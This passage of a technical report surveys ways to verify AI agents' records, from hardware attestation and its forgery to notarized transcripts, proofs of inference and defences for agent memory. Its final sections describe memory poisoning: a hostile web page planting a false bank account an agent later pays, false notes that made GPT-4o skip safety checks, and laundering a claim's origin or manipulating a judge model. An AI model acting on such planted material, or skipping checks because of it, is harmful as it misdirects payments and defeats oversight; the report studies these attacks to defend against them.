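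The supplier may be connected to a different machine from the one it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

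Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, because the whole check depends on its certificates. Outsiders can examine only part of what it makes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's GPU protection, calls the protection a major step forward but finds that it leaves some information around the encrypted data exposed and that its proprietary components are hard to analyse.

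### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that people with access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven describes one of the first, Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with hobbyist tools and second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a processor accept old data as current. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the fourth attack in the table, which a malicious cloud host can carry out with software alone.

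| Attack | Chips affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel, AMD | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA indirectly | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations |
| DDRop | Intel, AMD | Control of the server and a few minutes to fit the device | Described as low | Forged Intel attestations |
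| Mior | AMD | Control of the host's software | None | Forged AMD attestations |

The most serious result for a dispute over records is that attestations can be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, including software running without protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a separate, software-only attack that recovered a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

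The chip makers do not promise protection against the physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In its reply to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) recommended a setting on newer processors that adds some protection, and advised anyone relying on a machine to check how well it is physically protected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update.

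The companies' position makes sense for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't help a supplier whose customer owns the server. The manufacturer could work on the motherboard for as long as it liked. At $52 each, the 3,600 disputed pumps are worth $187,200, so the manufacturer might think it worthwhile to spend $1,000 on equipment to forge an attestation. Some research designs have the same limitation. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, assumes that the machine's owner is hostile but excludes physical attacks.

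One remedy is to check who manages the machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor it manages. After an ordinary attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the report is one the organisation has signed. This took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips.

A certificate from the manufacturer would be worthless to the supplier, since the manufacturer is the suspect. A certificate from a large cloud company would be much better, because the manufacturer's staff could not easily get into its data centre. The supplier would then have to trust the cloud company, which could attack the machine physically or use something like Mior on an affected processor. However, the cloud company has no obvious interest in the pumps.

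A dated ledger entry can protect old attestations just as it can protect old signatures. The two firms should therefore anchor attestation digests along with the log, so that a later theft of keys doesn't cast doubt on earlier reports.

### Notarized transcripts of calls to a provider

If the manufacturer rents its model from a hosting firm, it receives the model's answers over an encrypted web connection. The manufacturer can save the conversation, but the saved copy is weak evidence of what the model answered, because both ends of the connection share the keys that authenticate the messages. The manufacturer could write a different answer afterwards and make it look genuine.

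Grigor and colleagues use a third party, called a notary, to prevent this. Their system, VET, produces what they call Web Proofs:

1. The manufacturer's computer and the notary set up the connection to the provider together, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The computer sends the request and receives the answer, which the notary cannot read.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
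4. The manufacturer shows the verifier the relevant parts and hides others, such as its password for the service.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and compares the request with the agent's identity document.

The identity document lists the provider and model and includes a digest of the rule for building requests. If that rule fixes the system prompt, a request with an altered prompt will fail the check. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

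A Web Proof shows that the provider's server gave a particular answer to a particular request. If the model proposed ordering 400 pumps and a faulty tool ordered 4,000, the proof would show 400. The manufacturer could also notarize its connection to the supplier's ordering website to get evidence of the quantity the supplier confirmed.

Grigor and colleagues report that notarized calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. Their measurements for short messages show how much this depends on the model and on the length of the conversation:

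| Model | Direct call | First notarized message | 32nd notarized message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s (1.2×) | 8.9 s (1.9×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s (1.5×) | 7.3 s (3.3×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s (1.4×) | 6.6 s (3.7×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s (1.8×) | 6.0 s (6.7×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s (1.8×) | 5.9 s (7.9×) |

By the 32nd message, only one of the five models still took less than three times as long as a direct call. Over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, messages averaged 4.2 seconds each, about 2.3 times as long as direct calls. The delay grows because each request repeats the conversation so far, which gives the notary a longer transcript to process. Summarising older messages would limit this. Model size has little effect on the extra time, so the fastest models have the largest relative slowdown.

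An agent that acts once a second couldn't notarize every call, but it could notarize those that lead to large orders. For less sensitive data, the researchers suggest sending requests through a trusted execution environment (TEE) that attests to what passed through it. This added at most about 20% overhead, but the messages are unencrypted inside the TEE. The researchers combined both methods in a trading agent that fetched public prices through a TEE and notarized its calls to the model. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the TEE.

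The manufacturer can still choose what to reveal. It could ask the model the same question ten times, notarize every answer and show only the one it liked. The provider's billing records might show the other nine calls, if the provider agreed to disclose them. The manufacturer could also present an old proof as a new one. The researchers suggest adding timestamps or a randomness beacon to prevent this. In the pump case, the request could include the unique number from the supplier's quote.

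The notary also has to be honest, because it could collude with the manufacturer and sign a false transcript. Running the notary in a TEE makes this harder, though it added about 12% to the total time in tests. Splitting the role among several organisations would avoid depending on any one of them.

Grigor and colleagues make a bigger assumption, that the provider can be trusted to behave as described. If the hosting firm advertised the 70-billion-parameter model but answered with a smaller one to save money, the notary would still sign an accurate transcript of the smaller model's answer.

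## Proving that the recorded model produced an output

A published digest of the 70-billion-parameter model's weights would not reveal whether the hosting firm answered with a smaller model, because the firm can keep the advertised files on one server and run the smaller model on another. If the manufacturer ends up paying for 4,000 pumps, it may want to show that a smaller model caused the mistake.

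Hosts also serve models incorrectly by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that offered the open model Kimi K2. Some of their versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

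### Why the same model gives different answers

The weights are open, so an expert could download them, repeat the request and compare the answers. But an honest host would often fail this test. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The expert can reproduce those choices with the same seed, the number software uses to generate its random values, but rounding is harder to reproduce.

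Processors store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling.

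These errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can change completely. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers. Special software can make the results repeatable on one type of hardware, but the expert would then need the same hardware and software as the host.

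### How DiFR allows for rounding

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far the host's tokens are from those that a trusted copy of the model would have chosen:

1. The host gives the expert the request, the seed and the answer.
2. The expert feeds the request and the answer into the trusted copy together. This often runs three to five times faster than generating the answer again.
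3. At each position, the copy gives every possible token a score. The expert adds the random numbers that the seed produces.
4. The expert compares the highest total with the total for the token the host returned.

The difference at each position is:

*δ* = (*ℓ*[*t̂*] + *T* × *g*[*t̂*]) − (*ℓ*[*t\**] + *T* × *g*[*t\**])

*ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number for that token, and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The expert's preferred token is *t̂* and the host's is *t\**. If these are the same token, *δ* is zero. If their totals are 12.40 and 12.38, *δ* is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If their totals are 12.40 and 7.40, *δ* is 5, which would be much harder to explain by rounding.

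The expert's copy reads the host's earlier tokens, so one rounding error doesn't ruin the rest of the comparison. The expert then averages *δ* over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest. They measured how much text the method needs to separate honest hosts from faulty ones while keeping false alarms to 1%:

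| Fault | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights stored at 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
| The model's short-term working data stored at 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand |

The method could not reliably detect the temperature change in the largest model when honest hosts used different types of GPU.

DiFR needs this much text because a faulty configuration often produces the expected token more than 95% of the time. A pump order may be only 50 tokens long, so DiFR is better for checking a host's usual service than for checking one disputed answer. But if the host used a cheaper model for one answer in a thousand, the average over all its answers would barely change. The method might still expose a crude forgery, such as a "4,000" typed where the model would almost never have written it, because that token would have a very high *δ*.

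Somebody other than the host should choose the seed before the model runs. Suppose the model would answer "400" once in every hundred runs. A host that wanted that answer could try about a hundred seeds, keep one that produced it, and pass the check. The customer could choose the seed, or both sides could take it from a randomness beacon.

If a host won't let customers set a seed, customers of an open-weight model can still send test requests at temperature zero, which removes the random choice, and compare the replies with those of a trusted copy. They can also measure how likely the host's tokens are according to the trusted copy, but detecting faults such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text. A host can defeat this second check by adjusting the temperature of the cheaper model.

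A second version of DiFR compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing its output. The host sends a compressed sample of them with each answer, and the expert checks the sample against the trusted copy's activations. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it cannot show that the model wrote the text. An employee could type an order for 4,000 pumps, run the correct model on it and send valid activations. The method mainly removes the financial reason to cheat, since the host would have to run the full model anyway.

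### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Running a 70-billion-parameter model is far beyond a smart contract, but a contract can settle a disagreement between two servers that have run it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, present a protocol of this type, which works only if at least one of the servers is honest. The general method is:

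1. Each server publishes a commitment to the state of its calculation after every step.
2. The contract asks both servers for the state at the halfway point.
3. If the two states match, the first disagreement is in the second half. If they differ, it is in the first half.
4. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until only one step is left, then computes that step itself.

A calculation with a million steps takes 20 rounds, and the final step can be as small as one multiplication. The contract also needs the correct weight for that multiplication. If the developer has published a Merkle root of the model's weights, a server can supply the weight with an inclusion proof, and the contract can reject an incorrect weight.

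The servers must produce exactly the same bits, because otherwise rounding differences could cause a dispute between two honest servers. They therefore need software that performs every addition in a fixed order.

Paying two servers for every request is expensive, so many designs use an optimistic approach, in which a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. Some Ethereum rollups work this way. The host and the challenger each deposit money, and the loser's deposit is taken by the contract. If no honest party repeats the calculation, a false result becomes final.

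Checking may not pay enough to be worthwhile. If a check costs ten cents and the host cheats on one answer in 10,000, a checker needs a reward of more than $1,000 for each fraud it finds. Deposits also deter small frauds better than large ones. If checkers examined a random 1% of answers, the host would have to put down a deposit of about $18.5 million for faking an order the size of the disputed pump order, $187,200, to lose it money on average. The two firms would do better to check every large order.

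The challenge period also has to be long enough for a checker to run the model and get a transaction onto the blockchain, even during an outage. A purchasing agent that acts once a second cannot wait that long after each step. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a design that uses trusted hardware to give a provisional result in under a second, with later challenges and random zero-knowledge checks as a backup. In simulations, the design kept 99% of the throughput of a centralised service and added $0.07 per query. At one query per second, that would cost the manufacturer about $6,050 a day, so it would make sense only when the agent places an order.

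### Checking a sample of the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues also designed a check that needs only one server. The server computes the answer and commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. The client then follows a random path backwards through the model:

1. The client picks a random value in the output.
2. The server reveals that value and the values in the previous layer that it depends on.
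3. The client recomputes the output value from those inputs and the correct weights.
4. The client picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the original request.

For example, suppose a value depends on two inputs, 4 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1. The client computes the weighted sum, 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, and then applies the layer's non-linear function. If the server had committed to 1.6 for the sum, the client would reject the answer.

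The researchers found that the activations of different models tend to differ only in the later layers. A path always includes those layers, and it ends at the request, which the server cannot change. Checking values scattered at random through the model would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would usually pass even if the server had run a different model.

The server's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for older zero-knowledge proofs, though the new proofs are somewhat larger. In tests on an image classifier and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the check detected every substituted model that behaved very differently from the real one. Several attempts to forge activations that would pass the check failed.

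The guarantee is weaker than a full proof because the client checks only a few paths. If a forgery made 5% of all paths fail, a client would need to check about 60 random paths to have a 95% chance of catching it. The formal result also covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the real model. A 4-bit copy gives nearly the same answers, so it might well pass.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials in place of an ordinary Merkle tree. The server fits a polynomial to the activations and publishes a short commitment to it. The verifier chooses points to check, mainly in the layers that matter most to the output, and the server returns the values at those points with proofs that they match the commitment.

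The design is fast partly because it keeps the activations in a grid instead of flattening them into a list. In the researchers' test, fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with a list and 0.125 seconds with a two-dimensional grid. With Llama 2, the full system added 0.97% to the server's running time. Verification took 0.12% as long as running the model and needed no GPU.

The proofs show only that the server hasn't changed its activations since committing to them, not that the right model produced them. The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which points the verifier checks. The system also needs a trusted party to create its public parameters from a secret and keep that secret hidden, because anyone who learned it could forge proofs. In the pump dispute, neither the manufacturer nor its host should do this job.

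### How a zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof covers every step of the model's computation, and the verifier can check it without having the weights or rerunning the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in these proofs: commitments, sumcheck and lookups.

The host commits to the weights once and to the intermediate values of each run. It can then prove facts about those numbers without being able to change them.

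Sumcheck deals with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. Each number in the result is a long sum, and sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the total without adding up all the terms. The prover first writes the terms as values of a polynomial. For example, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* gives the four terms 1, 1, 3 and 6 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. To prove that they add up to 11:

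1. The prover adds up the terms over *y* and sends *g*(*x*) = 2 + 7*x*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 37.
3. The prover puts 5 in place of *x* and sends *h*(*y*) = 11 + 15*y*. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and computes *h*(4) = 71. The prover uses the commitment to prove that *f*(5, 4) is also 71.

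A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the verifier's random number almost always leaves the prover with another false claim, which the final check exposes. Real proofs do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the verifier can pick from a huge range of random numbers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

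Exponentials and some other functions are awkward to write as sums and products, so the prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and their correct outputs. A lookup proof then shows that every pair the prover used is in the table.

Software can replace the verifier's random numbers in this exchange with hashes of everything the prover has sent so far. This produces a file that anyone can check later, so the supplier's expert could check a proof in June without having taken part when it was created in March.

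### What the proofs cost

Proofs of this kind have become much cheaper. The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the others from Xia and colleagues:

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.69–0.94 s | CPU servers |
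| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.009 s | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and length of input, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The manufacturer's model probably uses all 70 billion, so its proofs would be slower.

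Attestable's figure equals 53 tokens per second. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the launch by the IT company noze, reports that the system handles up to 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B accepts, and that checking a proof takes less than a second. It adds that the system converts the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so the proof covers a slightly altered model. By 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The supplier's expert couldn't judge how hard such a proof would be to forge.

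FlashProve is open source. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. According to Pogorelec, the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

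If the purchasing agent made one such request per second, proving every request would keep about ten GPUs busy and produce 1.6 TB of proofs a day. Proving only the pump order would take about nine seconds of one GPU's time. The host could also answer immediately and make the proof later if somebody asked for it, but it would have to keep the request, the seed and the exact version of the model until then.

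Both the mathematics and the verifier's software must be correct. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. They also wrote a second verifier in Lean, which agreed with their fast verifier on every test proof. The developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

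Xia and colleagues found a more basic problem in a refactored version of zkLLM. That version didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights. Such a proof would be useless in the pump dispute, where the question is which weights the host used.

### 0.39 seconds or 18 days

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues divide 803 by 2,048 and get 0.39 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues, following an earlier paper, multiply 803 by 2,000 and get more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

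The two calculations assume different ways of proving an answer. A model generates text one token at a time, with one pass per token, and proving all 2,000 passes separately would take 18 days. Once the answer is complete, a single pass over the whole text recomputes the model's prediction at every position, as DiFR's check does. Proving that one pass would take about 13 minutes, plus the time to prove that the host chose each token correctly. DeepProve already proves a whole generated sequence at once.

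The 18-day estimate is therefore far too high for a prover that works this way. Karvonen and colleagues also estimate 23 days for committing to the model 2,000 times, at 986 seconds each, but the host can reuse one commitment because the weights don't change between tokens.

The figure of 0.39 seconds is too low for short texts. When Xia and colleagues halved the input to a 7-billion-parameter model from 2,048 tokens to 1,024, the proving time for one layer fell only from 47.8 to 33.6 seconds. A short pump order would therefore take more proving time per token than a long report.

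### Proofs of fine-tuning

If the manufacturer has fine-tuned the model for purchasing, a proof can show how it produced its version from the developer's release. VeriLoRA, one of the systems in Xia and colleagues' survey, proves that each training step used the committed weights and data. It works with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving each step took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At the slower rate, proving a thousand steps would take nearly three days. Another system, zkLLMPoT, proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, without proving the training steps. Neither kind of proof shows whether someone manipulated the training data. If a manager had filled the data with examples that favoured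 a friend's firm, VeriLoRA would prove that the manufacturer had trained on those examples, but an auditor would still have to read them to find the bias.

### A large model with a small one inside

When the weights are private, a host can pass a zero-knowledge check while doing much less computation than its customers expect. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a host that advertises a large model but fills it with the weights of a small one. The host sets the remaining weights so that the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, or so that most of the model's width does nothing useful. It then commits to this hollow model and answers requests with the small one.

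The large model and the small one give the same answers, so the host can produce a valid proof for the large one whenever somebody asks. The proven claim is true, because the advertised design with the committed weights does give that output, but the proof doesn't show how much computation the host used to produce it. A customer could pay for a 70-billion-parameter model and get the quality of a 7-billion-parameter one.

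Public reference weights prevent this. The expert can download the developer's release, compute the commitment and compare it with the host's. A hollow model has different weights, so the commitments won't match. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude models with public reference weights from their attack, and this exclusion covers the manufacturer's open-weight model. With a closed model, customers can confirm that the provider uses the same committed weights every time, but they need other evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities, that those weights are worth the price.

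### What a blockchain adds to each method

A blockchain contributes most to dispute games, because a contract can hold the deposits, enforce the deadlines and compute the last step. For the other methods, it mainly records when a commitment was made. A sampling check is worthless if the server can choose its activations after seeing which path the client will check, so the server has to commit to them first. A ledger can show that it did, but a signed message to the client can also show this.

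| Method | What a passed check shows | Cost | What users have to trust | What a blockchain adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | The host usually runs the stated model and settings | Almost nothing for the host; the checker runs the model | The checker's copy of the model, and a seed the host didn't choose | A date for the seed and answer |
| Dispute game | No challenger proved the result wrong in time | At least one extra run, and a wait | At least one honest checker, and identical arithmetic | Deposits, deadlines and a referee |
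| Sampled paths | The host probably didn't use a very different model | Milliseconds | Statistical evidence about how models differ | Proof that the commitment came before the challenge |
| TensorCommitments | The sampled activations match the commitment | About 1% more server time | The party that set up the parameters, and the choice of points | Proof that the commitment came before the challenge |
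| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this output | 72–94 times ordinary serving for FlashProve | The cryptography and the verifier's code | A dated commitment to the weights |

A smart contract can also check some zero-knowledge proofs and release a payment only if they pass. FlashProve's 18.78 MB proofs are much too large for an Ethereum transaction, so a contract could store only a digest of each proof, and computers outside the blockchain would have to check the proof itself.

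The contract's author also has to require a proof. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of evidence an agent's blockchain transaction can carry, including zero-knowledge proofs, fraud proofs with a challenge period and hardware attestations. The list also includes the option of providing no proof, which the manufacturer's contract would allow if it only stored log digests.

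## Agent memory that is unaltered but poisoned

A proof can show that the right model wrote an order for 4,000 pumps, but the model may still have ordered them because of something in the agent's memory, which is the set of notes the agent keeps between sessions. Unlike the model's weights, the memory changes throughout the day. The agent writes most of the entries itself, often by summarising text from strangers.

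### Committing to a memory that keeps changing

A log of changes solves the first of these problems. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a defence for agent memory, builds one as follows:

1. Each writer (the user, the agent or a tool) has a private key and signs its own entries. The signature covers the text, the time, a trust label, and digests of the source material and of what the agent was reading.
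2. The software adds a digest of each entry's identifier and signature to a Merkle log.
3. To delete an entry, the software adds a marker that names the entry and the reason. The original digest stays in the log.
4. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks its signature and inclusion proof, and drops the entry if either fails.

This stops people from editing the store directly. If the purchasing manager opened the database and changed "delivers late" to "reliable" in a note about a friend's firm, the signature would no longer match and the agent would never see the note. The manufacturer could still edit the store because it holds the keys. Ouyang and Hou keep the log's root on the machine that runs the agent, so the supplier would also need the manufacturer to anchor that root elsewhere.

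Some systems give each memory a score that affects how readily the agent retrieves it, so someone can also make a memory harder to retrieve by lowering its score, without changing its text. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) therefore signs and chains every score change, which took about 5 milliseconds and 970 bytes per change.

### A false note with a valid signature

Suppose the purchasing agent reads a hostile web page while comparing suppliers. The page falsely claims that a well-known pump maker has a new bank account, and the agent saves the claim to memory in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent retrieves the note while paying an invoice and sends the money to the attacker.

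Researchers call this memory poisoning. The agent wrote the note itself, so the signature is valid, and the Merkle root covers the note. Anchoring that root on a blockchain would only prove that the false note had existed, unaltered, since March.

Filters that look for suspicious text may not help either. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false statements to a memory benchmark, about 1.2% of its contents. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 statements, which contained no instructions. Rejecting them would have required access to the right answers. The attack was more targeted than the 1.2% figure suggests, because the test included three false memories for each question, worded to resemble it.

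A ledger can expose one kind of false note, a report that the agent has already completed a safety check. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a separate hash-chained record of the checks that the agent's software has actually run. The agent may skip a check only if it appears in that record. Reworded false notes made GPT-4o skip a check in 295 of 300 trials without a defence, and in none with the record. The method works because a real check leaves a trace inside the system. It protects only the decisions that the company connects to it, and it cannot show who owns a bank account.

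### How MemLineage carries distrust forward

Ouyang and Hou also record which memories influenced each new one. Every entry lists its "parents", the entries that the agent was reading when it wrote it, and gives each a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. Trust labels run from 0 for trusted material, such as the user's own instructions, to 3 for external material, such as web pages. A derived entry takes the worst label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

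label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

Suppose the note about the bank account draws on the web page (label 3, weight 0.9) and the user's request to compare suppliers (label 0, weight 0.6). With *τ* at 0.3, both parents count and the note gets label 3. If the agent later uses the note in a monthly summary, the summary gets label 3 too, provided the note's weight is above 0.3. Ouyang and Hou repeat this argument to prove that distrust reaches the end of any chain in which every link's weight exceeds the threshold.

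When the agent tries to do something sensitive, such as making a payment or sending an email, a gate checks the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. It can refuse the action, ask a person, or replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source, such as the account number on a verified bill. The agent can still use distrusted memories to answer ordinary questions.

The main test compared three configurations against three attacks:

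| Attack | No defence | Signatures and Merkle log only | Full MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry without a recognised key | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poison arrives by a permitted route and gets the agent's signature | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The agent summarises hostile text into a new note | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These attack success rates come from a deterministic test program with fixed attack steps and no live model, so each attack either always works or always fails. Ouyang and Hou ran the tests 1,000 times with identical results, but that consistency doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

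Signatures prove who wrote an entry, so they stop only the first attack. In the other two, the agent's own signature is genuine. The derivation rule stops those, and it would work just as well in an ordinary database that nobody had tampered with. The signature protects the trust label and list of parents that the rule uses, so the purchasing manager couldn't relabel a web page's claim as trusted. None of the three configurations used the derivation rule without signatures, so the table cannot show how much this protection adds.

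A smaller test used live models, which summarised an untrusted document in one session and could act on the summary in the next. Without a defence, one model took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, another did so in 2 of 10, and a third model never did. With MemLineage, no model took the attacker's action, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 16% for the first model and 28% for the second.

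The checks are fast. Writing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72, whereas a call to a large language model typically takes at least 100 milliseconds.

The weights are the weakest part of the design. The simplest method gives full weight to everything the agent was reading, which is cautious but can mark harmless notes as untrusted. Another uses a second language model to score each parent's influence. In one scripted test, this judge model's scores started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each successive summary, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. That left the fifth summary with no parent above the threshold *τ* of 0.3, and MemLineage treats such an entry as trusted. An attacker could exploit this with a long chain of summaries, or with text that leads the judge model to give low scores.

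A lower threshold closed these gaps in the scripted tests, but it cannot help if the software never recorded the web page as a parent. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without recorded parents. It also blocks harmless reminders that users saved directly.

### Authority based on origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that defences should not rely on a memory's text or its derivation record, because an attacker can influence both. An attacker could hide, or "launder", a false claim's origin in three ways:

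- The agent paraphrases the claim, and the link to its source disappears.
- A trusted tool repeats the claim, which then appears to come from the tool.
- Several planted items agree with one another and look like independent confirmation.

Louck criticises MemLineage in particular because an attacker can manipulate its judge, after which the lack of evidence counts as trust.

In the proposed alternative, trusted software labels each memory by the channel it came through, whatever its text claims. External material, and anything the agent or a tool produces from it, cannot justify a consequential action. Paying the new bank account would require either confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, or the user's approval of that exact payment with a single-use authorisation.

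This approach is closer to MemLineage than it appears from the criticism. To pass a label on, the software still needs a derivation record showing what the agent or tool was working from. Unlike MemLineage, the approach has no influence score that can be lowered, doesn't treat missing evidence as trust, and also passes the label through tools. MemLineage's full-weight setting already does much the same for the agent's own summaries.

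Louck used a program that checks every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots and up to two sessions, and it required two confirmations. For defences based on text or derivation records, the program found a three-step attack that stores a claim, paraphrases it and then acts on it. It also found an attack when the origin labels were switched off. With the full design, none of the 3,270 reachable states was unsafe. A further check confirmed that no single step breaks the safety condition, but Louck extended the result to any number of memories and sessions with an argument made by hand. The safety results all assume that the origin labels are correct.

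Louck then tested the design with eight language models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the text | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation record | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

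The 47% was measured on a simplified version of MemLineage that Louck wrote, not on MemLineage's own software. In the simplified version, paraphrasing breaks the link to the source, so its failure against paraphrasing is partly built in. A stricter version, which refused actions when the record was inconclusive, stopped the paraphrasing attacks but still let through 74% of the attacks that used a trusted tool. It also blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive record.

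The table's last column shows the drawback of origin-bound authority. A person has to approve any legitimate action that depends on outside information, unless two trusted sources have confirmed that information. Removing the option of confirmation by two sources reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist in practice. A manufacturer that often buys from new suppliers might have so many approval requests that its managers stop reading them.

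The design also lets false memories influence ordinary answers. If a manager asked the agent for the pump maker's account number before approving the payment, the agent could repeat the false one. Hiding all external material would prevent this but do more harm. When Karunanidhi ranked memories by origin and the true answers had come through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

Louck keeps a hash-chained log of every decision to allow or refuse an action. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed, so it helps only with later audits.

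### Restoring an old memory

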